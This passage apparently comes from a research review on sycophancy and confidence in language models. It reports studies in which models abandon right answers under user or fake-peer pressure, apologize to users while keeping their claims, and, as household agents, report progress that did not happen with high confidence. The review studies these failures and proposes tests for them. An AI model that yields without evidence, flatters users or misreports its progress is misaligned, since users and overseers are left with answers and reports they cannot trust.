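In another experiment, the models answered open-ended questions and stated their confidence. They then read three identical messages from supposed peers, which contradicted their answer and gave a justification. These peers, too, were right whenever the model had been wrong. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models changed their answers after these challenges than in a control condition where the prompt only asked for a final answer.

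| | User's challenge: right answers abandoned | User's challenge: wrong answers corrected | Three peers: right answers abandoned | Three peers: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 16.4 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 16.2 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.9 | 58.4 | 12.0 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.6 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 0.68 → 0.67 |
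| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 72.8 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 0.93 → 0.88 |

No model's average confidence changed by more than 0.05 after three identical messages. When the models instead read real answers from other models, the largest change was a 0.079 rise, for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up about two-thirds of its correct answers when three peers contradicted it, and its average confidence rose.

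Steady average confidence isn't necessarily a mistake in this experiment, because the peers also corrected many wrong answers. If Luna had started with 45% of its answers right, as it did on the benchmark's other questions, it would have ended with about 64% right at the rates Jawaid and colleagues measured. A small rise in confidence would then be reasonable, but its average of 95% would still be much too high.

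Users can't tell from a model's stated confidence when it has abandoned a right answer. In one example, two models gave the same right answer, and only one kept it after a challenge, but both stated 99% confidence before and after. The model that switched also described three holes next to a square, but those holes weren't in the image.

A model that seldom gives in may be ignoring challenges. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest right answers after a user's challenge (6.2 points above the control), but it also corrected the fewest wrong ones (15.4). Grok 4.6 gave up nearly as few and corrected almost twice as many. Grok gave in more often on harder questions, 2% of the time when it only had to read something off the image and 26% when it had to work out the effect of a change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in about two-thirds of the time on both kinds of question.

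The effect of three identical messages is hard to justify, because repeating a reason adds little to it. Real answers from other models had much less influence, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since real peers sometimes agree with the model and the invented ones never did.

The control condition is important because some models change their answers without being challenged. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.8% of its correct answers when the prompt only asked for its final answer. The researchers turned reasoning off for some models, including the two GPT-5.6 models, and set it to low for most of the others. With more reasoning, the models might have checked the image again and given in less often.

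### Agents after a failed action

An agent can often tell from its surroundings that something went wrong, without a user's correction. In the household tasks, Yang and colleagues had the agent state its confidence in its forecast at every step. They also interfered with some actions, for example by making the agent drop an object it was holding. The agent got no error message and could detect these failures only from the next image and description of the scene.

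In 87.5% of successive reports, the forecast stayed the same, and nearly all of these forecasts predicted complete success. The researchers therefore looked at how confidence changed when the forecast didn't. As it should, confidence generally fell in all eight models after an explicit error message, such as one stating that the agent couldn't reach a place. It also rightly fell when the agent reported that it had lost progress.

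The models also became more confident after reporting progress, even when there hadn't been any. In one task, the agent had to wash its face and eat some bread. It ate an eggplant instead and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another, the researchers' interference made the agent drop a mop it needed for the task, and it reported no change with 99% confidence.

On average, confidence in the forecast rose less after a false report of progress than after a true one, so the models could tell the two apart to some extent. But when an agent changed its forecast along with a false report, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by an average of 31 percentage points, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27. The agent had treated its own mistaken report as evidence. Instructing the agent to become less confident after an error wouldn't help in these cases, because it didn't recognize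 the error.

Even when an agent gets a clear error message, the record of the failure can make it more likely to repeat the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Gumaan tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office, where they could search files, look up contacts and create calendar events. Each test included a tool call that was bound to fail, for example because it lacked a required detail. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that call before the attempt, and again once the conversation included the failed call and its error message.

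After a call failed, the probability that the models assigned to it, among four possible calls, rose from 6% to 54% on average. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure, compared with 0% before the attempt.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The change can then be split into two parts:

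change in log P(failed call) = effect of the call's text + effect of the failure message

The call's text accounted for 83% of the total. Its presence in the conversation made the model more likely to write it again, and the error message did little to offset this. In a second test, with short computer programs, the error message made the model slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but the program's text had a far larger effect.

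This explains why some obvious remedies failed. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition, because the call's text was still in the conversation. Deleting the attempt was the worst option, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect and ended exact repetition.

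Within each model family, the larger models showed a smaller effect. Based on this trend, Gumaan calculates that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but argues against relying on that figure because it ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which single model is left out. The result therefore doesn't show that a leading commercial model would repeat its failed calls. The study shows what the models were likely to do next, but Gumaan didn't ask them how confident they were.

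### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they measure confidence in different answers. Suppose a model is 92% sure of answer A, a user objects, and the model switches to B with 95% confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the first answer, so they would report a fall from 92% to 5% or less. Jawaid and colleagues tracked confidence in whichever answer the model gave, so they would report a rise of three points. A claim that a model's confidence "didn't move" after a challenge could therefore describe a model that ignored the challenge or one that accepted it completely.

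A model's response also depends on what the message contains. In some studies, the model could simply copy an answer from the challenge. An adviser who disagrees on a two-choice question reveals the other answer, and most challenges in the experiments with diagrams supplied a complete answer. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the model had to work out the new answer itself. This difference may explain why models seem easy to sway in some studies and resistant to feedback in others.

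The presence of a model's own earlier text may explain part of the resistance. It made Gemma 3 12B more confident in its answer and made Gumaan's small models more likely to repeat a failed call. The causes may differ, though. The text alone seems to have been enough to affect the small models, but probably not Gemma, whose preference for its answer disappeared when the prompt credited that answer to another model.

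Models also differ too much to generalize about how they react to criticism. Given the same images and challenges, they abandoned right answers at rates 6 to 73 percentage points above the control, depending on the model. The earliest studies tested models that are now several generations old, and later studies used different tasks, so the results can't show whether models have improved.

Most of these experiments can show only whether confidence moved in the right direction, not whether it moved by the right amount. For example, an agent that lowers its forecast from 90% to 85% after an error message might be reacting too little or too much, depending on how often agents that receive such a message still complete the task. The latitude experiment is the exception because its prompts stated how reliable the adviser was.

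## Testing whether a change of confidence follows the source or the tone

When a user objects and a chatbot replies "You're right, I apologize", it has often kept its original claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models on questions of fact, explanation and advice, and had another model classify the 32,340 replies. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example with praise or an apology, but kept their original claim in 65% of all replies. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim, compared with 68% of the replies without one, so an apology was a weak sign that the answer had changed.

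The models apologized more often when the same criticism was worded more strongly. Each challenge came in three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. About 96% of their first answers to the factual questions were right, so there was usually no error to apologize for.

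In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a similar mismatch in small open models. After the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. When Qwen3-4B kept a right answer, it never conceded in words, but it abandoned 14% of its right answers.

Added hedges are no better as a sign that a model has reassessed a claim. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed. When GPT-6 Astra only polished a paragraph, it added 0.04 qualifications per 100 words that the paragraph didn't support and retracted 0.2% of the original claims. When it first wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the text to address that review, the figures were 1.87 per 100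 words and 25%, although the paragraph contained the same evidence.

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared other GPT-6 Astra rewrites with the full papers. Of 48 claims the rewrites had changed, both students judged 28 changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They also examined 60 qualifications added by three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Asking a model to check a text can therefore help it find real overstatements, but most of the qualifications it adds are redundant for a careful reader.

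A test has to look for four different failures.

| Failure | What the record of the exchange shows |
|---|---|
| Yielding without evidence | The user supplied nothing new, but the answer changed or its confidence fell sharply. |
| Humble wording, unchanged claim | The reply concedes or apologizes, but the claim and its confidence are the same as before. |
| Hedging everything | Confidence fell in claims that the correction had nothing to do with. |
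| Ignoring a good correction | A reliable source contradicts the claim, but the claim stands. |

Counting how often a model changes its answers doesn't show whether it can tell right corrections from wrong ones. A model that never changes an answer never yields to a wrong suggestion, but it also ignores every right one. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) therefore measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones. In tests of seven assistants, willingness to update did not by itself mean that a model was selective.

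### Pressure and evidence tested separately

Ma and colleagues, whose distinction between pressure and evidence messages appeared earlier, measured the two kinds of change in the same models. After each model answered a question, they tried three follow-up messages:

- In the pressure condition, the user suggested a particular wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure.
- In the evidence condition, the message presented a reference note that supported the right answer.
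- In the user-evidence condition, the message gave the same note after the words "I think".

They then calculated two rates:

Unsupported yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure / all right first answers

Rational updating rate = wrong answers corrected after the note / all wrong first answers

The questions covered common misconceptions, little-known facts, algebra, and claims to mark as true or false. The table gives averages over the four sets.

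| | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating, reference note | Rational updating, same note as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 yielded far less than the others but updated only somewhat less, so the two rates don't have to rise and fall together. These averages combine tasks with very different results. Qwen3 abandoned 4% of its right answers in algebra and 36% on the true-or-false claims. Those claims have only two possible answers, so any change from a wrong answer is a correction, and a model that switched after every message would score 100% on both rates.

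Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of responses, making the preferred response in each pair more likely. The preferred response kept a right answer under pressure in one set of pairs and adopted the right answer after a note in the other. Joint training used both sets. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Yielding, pressure training only | Updating, pressure training only | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
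|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the true-or-false claims, training the model to resist pressure made it keep a higher percentage of its right answers but accept a lower percentage of good corrections, and the loss was larger than the gain. Across all four models, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the models got worse at updating with at least one form of the note, although a few of the declines were only one to three points.

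Ma and colleagues stress that the trade-off persists under joint training, which gave mixed results in 7 of the 16 combinations. But for Llama 3.1, joint training removed nearly all of the damage on the true-or-false claims while keeping most of the gain. Much of the trade-off may therefore come from training only on examples where the right response is to stand firm, since a model can do well on these by never changing its answer. Qwen3's results are harder to explain. It yielded least to begin with, but training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four question sets.

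The notes in this experiment always supported the right answer. A model that followed any text labeled a reference note would get a perfect updating score, so the test should also include false and irrelevant notes.

### Room to reconsider

A challenge without evidence can still lead to a justified change if it prompts the model to check its work. Lee's experiments show that the result depends partly on how much the model can write before giving its final answer. After such a challenge, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on the MMLU exam when limited to 96 tokens, and 43% when allowed up to 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8% to 14%.

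Whether such challenges help overall depends on how many answers are right to start with. If a is the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of questions correctly. With long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (c) and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones (k), so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points. Accuracy falls instead when initial accuracy is above c/(c + k), which is 76% here. Asking "are you sure?" could therefore raise a model's accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, even if c and k are the same for both.

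Reply length also matters for the trade-off. Lee tried to reduce yielding in Qwen3-4B by steering its activations while it answered without written reasoning. The strongest steering cut the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. With long replies, the two looked less like a single behavior, because a probe trained to predict which wrong answers the model would correct no longer helped to predict which right ones it would abandon. Lee didn't repeat the Qwen3-4B steering with long replies, so it is unclear whether it would be more selective in that case.

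### Who makes a claim and who sees the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer to users in particular or to any claim in the prompt. They took multiple-choice questions that two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, a friend of the user, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model had called.

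The models followed each of these sources some of the time, but they followed credible sources much more often than they followed users. They also followed the user somewhat more often than the friend, although neither gave a reason. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the professor's option.

In another version, the prompt stated that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as that figure rose. They were right to do so, but how much more often also matters. Suppose a question has ten options, a model is 90% sure of its own answer, and the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options. If the source is right 90% of the time and endorses a different answer, the two answers should be equally likely. If it is right 50% of the time, the model's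 answer should be nine times as likely as the source's, and if it is right 20% of the time, 36 times as likely. The model should therefore hardly ever switch for either of the weaker sources. Shapira and colleagues picked wrong options that another model found plausible, which would shift the balance somewhat toward the source.

To find out whether models were trying to please the user, the researchers varied the audience. In one prompt, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In another, they told it that only a private grader would see it. Both prompts included the statement that only factual correctness counted. The user's mistaken belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases. To check that the models could use the information about the audience, the researchers ran a separate task with a choice that earned points only if the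 user received the reply.

The audience result is evidence against the idea that models tell users what they want to hear but answer others honestly. Training for human approval may still play a role, because it could create a tendency to defer regardless of who is reading.

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often each model adopted a suggestion from a user with how often it adopted the same suggestion from a credible source. On half of these questions, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right.

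| | Followed the user | Followed a credible source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

A test that included only users would rank Opus 5 far ahead. When both columns are included, Opus 5 looks unlikely to change its answer for any speaker, and Sonnet 5 distinguishes more between speakers but accepts what nearly all of them say. The 27% isn't clearly a fault, because most of the credible sources were a single sentence, such as a professor's opinion, with no document to read, and half of the suggestions were wrong.

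When the researchers added instructions against deferring to users, the models also followed credible sources less often. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 for the four commercial models. All the prompts asked for only an option letter, so the models had little room for the kind of written check that helped in Lee's experiments. That may have made the two behaviors look more strongly related than they would be in ordinary conversation.

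### Components that support both behaviors

Shapira and colleagues also estimated which weights (the numbers a model learns in training) contributed most to deference to users in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They left out the weights that mattered for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million. The models then deferred to users less and performed almost normally on reading, factual and programming tasks. They also accepted fewer corrections from experts, references and tools, including corrections of wrong answers, although the researchers had used no examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

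When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only examples of deference to credible sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70% to 85% overlap, and selecting weights for a fact-retrieval task gave far less. The mechanisms therefore seem partly shared, and the many weights that differ might allow a more selective method.

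Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. On the misconception questions, they ranked each model's neurons by their influence on yielding and again by their influence on updating, and 32 to 45 of the top 50 appeared in both rankings. The activation changes that accompanied the two behaviors also pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84. But they measured both changes against a run with no follow-up message, so part of the similarity could come from receiving any message. Lee found a cosine of 0.785 in a comparable test, then got values of 0.6 to 0.9 after shuffling the labels, and withdrew the measurement. The experiment that set weights to zero is more convincing because it changed one behavior and then observed the other.

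### Measuring the pull of the user's opinion

BASIL, the method by Atwell and colleagues that checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent, also separates the effect of an opinion from the effect of whose opinion it is. The researchers asked for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger who believed the outcome would occur, and with the user ("I") holding that belief. The effect of the user is the change in log-odds between the last two:

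user effect = log(p_user/(1 − p_user)) − log(p_stranger/(1 − p_stranger))

If a model states 60% when a stranger holds the belief and 70% when the user does, the effect in log-odds is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44. Log-odds are useful here because a move from 95% to 99% requires more evidence than one from 50% to 54%, and is correspondingly larger on this scale.

| | Effect of a stranger's belief | Additional effect when the user holds it |
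|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

An effect of 0.62 would move a model from 50% to 65%, and one of 0.08 would move it to 52%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total change also occurred when the belief was a stranger's rather than the user's. Without that comparison, the model would look quite deferential to users. The comparison works only if the user has no better information than the stranger, and it doesn't show that the model changed its confidence by the right amount in response to the stranger.

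*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's ordinary wording follows the user's apparent belief. The researchers generated 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, some sympathetic to the claim and others skeptical. Two model judges estimated the probability implied by each prompt and each reply. The same judges checked the prompts for new evidence, and the researchers dropped any prompt that either judge flagged. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the prompt's, multiplied by 100. If a user's apparent belief rises from 30% to 70%, a model with a score of 28 will go from sounding, say, 50% sure to sounding about 62% sure.

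In conversation, deference scores for the leading models in August 2026 ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the user assigned a task that assumed their claim was true, every model deferred more. Scores then ranged from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered, so the higher scores don't simply reflect requests for fiction or debate practice. A model that resists a user's opinion in a discussion may still accept it when asked to write a report that assumes it.

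The exact scores depend on which model writes the prompts. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the conversational prompts that GPT-5.4 mini wrote than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking stayed much the same. Wording can change the results even more. In an experiment from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with false claims 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it addressed the model as an expert. A test that uses only one wording can therefore show almost any level of deference, depending on the wording chosen.

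### Crossing tone with source content

A tester can separate the effect of tone from the effect of evidence by varying each independently. The simplest version uses two tones, polite and insistent, and either no document or a document that contradicts the answer. The insistent message must contain no more information than the polite one, and the document must be identical in both tones. In the invented example below, four models each start with 90% confidence in the same answer, and the table gives their confidence in it after each message.

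| Invented model | Polite, no document | Insistent, no document | Polite, document | Insistent, document | Tone effect | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the source | 88% | 86% | 32% | 30% | −2 | −56 |
| Follows the tone | 85% | 45% | 70% | 30% | −40 | −15 |
| Doubts itself after any reply | 50% | 48% | 47% | 45% | −2 | −3 |
| Ignores corrections | 90% | 90% | 88% | 88% | 0 | −2 |

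The tone effect is the average change from polite to insistent, and the source effect is the average change from no document to the document. For the model that follows the tone, they are

Tone effect = [(45 − 85) + (30 − 70)] / 2 = −40

Source effect = [(70 − 85) + (30 − 45)] / 2 = −15

With an insistent user and a document, this model ends at 30% confidence, the same as the model that follows the source, so a reader couldn't tell the two apart from that conversation alone.

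The last two rows have almost the same effects but opposite problems. The confidence before the message distinguishes them, because in one row confidence fell from 90% to about 50% whatever the user wrote, and in the other it hardly changed. A control message that only asks for a final answer would show how much of that fall comes from asking twice.

Averages can also hide an effect that depends on source and tone together. Suppose a model's confidence stays at 88% unless an insistent user supplies the document, when it drops to 30%. The document changes the model's confidence only when the user is insistent, but the average effects of source and tone are both −29 points, which suggests that each matters separately. The combined effect is visible only in the four individual figures.

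The tester can judge whether the source effect is the right size by converting it to log-odds. For the model that follows the source, the document lowers the log-odds by about 2.7, which divides the odds by about 15. If the document is twenty times as likely to turn up when the answer is wrong as when it is right, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the model should have divided the odds by 20, so it reacted slightly too little.

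A fuller test would add supporting documents, irrelevant documents, and documents from a source the prompt describes as unreliable. It would include questions the model first got wrong as well as ones it got right, use several wordings of each tone, and repeat each combination of conditions to average out the randomness in sampling. It would also let the model reply in full and record its answer as well as its confidence, since a fall in confidence in one answer can mean either that the model doubts it or that it has switched to another.

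### An audit for a single exchange

The crossed test measures a model's habits over many questions. To examine a single correction, the designs above can be combined into an audit. The following procedure is a synthesis, and none of these studies tested it as a whole:

1. Before the correction, record each claim in the answer, its basis and its confidence. Note which claims depend on others.
2. Identify what new information arrived. An objection, an opinion, a document and a tool result are different kinds of input, and a message may contain none of them beyond the objection.
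3. Open the source and check that it exists, that it supports the correction as worded, and that it is about the right thing.
4. Before reading the model's reply, predict which claims should move, in which direction and roughly how far.
5. Compare the revised claims and confidence with the prediction, leaving out apologies and other remarks about the exchange.
6. If the model can be run again, repeat the exchange from the same point with the tone changed and the evidence unchanged.

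For example, suppose the user replies to the earlier museum answer with a corrected page from the city's calendar, which gives 28 March, not 31 March, as the end of the winter timetable. The table compares a prediction with an invented reply that begins with a long apology.

| Claim | Before | Predicted | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum closes on Mondays during its winter timetable. | 95% | 95% | 80% |
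| The winter timetable runs until 31 March. | 95% | 5% | 60% |
| The museum will be closed on Monday 30 March. | 72% | 30% | 55% |
| The building used to be a railway station. | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The chatbot lowered all four confidence figures, but it still rates the wrong date as more likely than not. It also lowered its confidence in the building's history, which has nothing to do with the calendar. It therefore hedged on everything and failed to act on a good correction. Average confidence would not reveal either failure, because it fell, as it should have.

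Writing the prediction before seeing the reply matters because almost any change can seem reasonable afterward. Rough ranges are enough. Two careful people may disagree about the 30%, but they should agree that confidence in the claim about the railway station should not change.

### Fabricated and weak sources

A source should change a model's confidence only if the source is reliable. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found in *SycEval* that rebuttals with citations caused more changes from right answers to wrong ones than other rebuttals did. An invented reference can therefore do more damage than insistence alone. A crossed test with only genuine documents would miss this weakness, because a model that trusts every citation would do very well on it.

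The way information reaches the model can be misleading too. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to follow the result of a lookup tool. But most models followed the same answer nearly as often when the user merely said that a tool had returned it. A system that keeps tool records can tell these cases apart, and an audit should treat the user's report as unverified until someone finds the record.

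Often neither the model nor the auditor can open the source. If a user quotes a notice that nobody can find, the model should give it some weight, since most people don't invent notices, but less than it would give a document that had been checked. It should tell the user that the answer depends on whether the notice is genuine, as it would with an anonymous web page.

### When a user's word is good evidence

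Users sometimes know more than any source the model can reach. If a user writes that she is outside the museum and the doors are open, her message is much better evidence about today's opening hours than a website. People are also usually the best source on their own symptoms, plans and preferences. Botas and colleagues give the example of a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis, which nobody would call deference for its own sake. They chose claims about the wider world, where users are unlikely to know something the model doesn't, so their score doesn't apply to conversations about the user's own life.

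In a crossed test, the report from outside the museum should be grouped with the documents, even though it has no link, because it describes something the user was in a position to know. A bare opinion can also be weak evidence, as the earlier estimates from real conversations suggest.

Ma and colleagues found lower updating rates when they presented a reference note as the user's own view. They want a model to update at a high rate either way, but for an obscure fact it is reasonable to give the user's view somewhat less weight, because the user may have misremembered. The notes for the algebra questions were worked solutions, which anyone can check line by line, so it shouldn't matter who supplied them. Yet Gemma 3 4B corrected 76% of its wrong algebra answers when the solution came as a reference note and 52% when it came as the user's view. That drop is better evidence that the model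 is making a mistake than the similar drop on obscure facts.

### Errors by model judges

Most of these studies use language models to classify replies, and these judges are least reliable on what matters most, whether the claim changed. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, the judge and a human annotator agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply contained an apology (a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their kappa was only 0.52 on whether the claim had stayed the same, softened, been dropped or been replaced. Two human annotators reached a similar 0.54. Both figures rose to 0.67 when the only choices were keeping or dropping the claim.

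Judges can also mistake tone for substance. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite comments that told people on an internet forum they had behaved badly, so that the comments acknowledged the other person's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored considerably higher on common measures of sycophancy. People rated their quality 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Training a model to score lower on these sycophancy measures could make it ruder without making it more independent.

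The opposite bias is to score hedged text higher. Liao and colleagues had two models review the revised paragraphs, then removed only the unsupported qualifications and asked for new reviews. The overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10. Removing more words lowered the score further, so part of the fall may reflect lost content. Even so, a developer who used such scores in training could teach a model to add qualifications whether or not the evidence called for them.

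A judge also needs the right evidence. In another part of that study, a judge given only a summary sheet of each paper's methods and results labelled some of the papers' claims as overstated. Two PhD students reviewed 12 of those labels and agreed with none. They also reviewed 12 labels that called a claim supported, and agreed with nine.

Where possible, it is safer to have a program compare the model's answers before and after, such as two dates, option letters or percentages, than to ask a judge whether the model has reconsidered. Lee read each final answer from the probabilities of the four option letters, because programs that searched the text often picked up an option the model had only mentioned. For free text, a judge could receive the claims from before and after, without the apologies or the user's message, and decide whether they mean the same thing. People should then check a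 sample of its verdicts, with extra cases in which the tone suggests a change but the claim stays the same, or the reverse.
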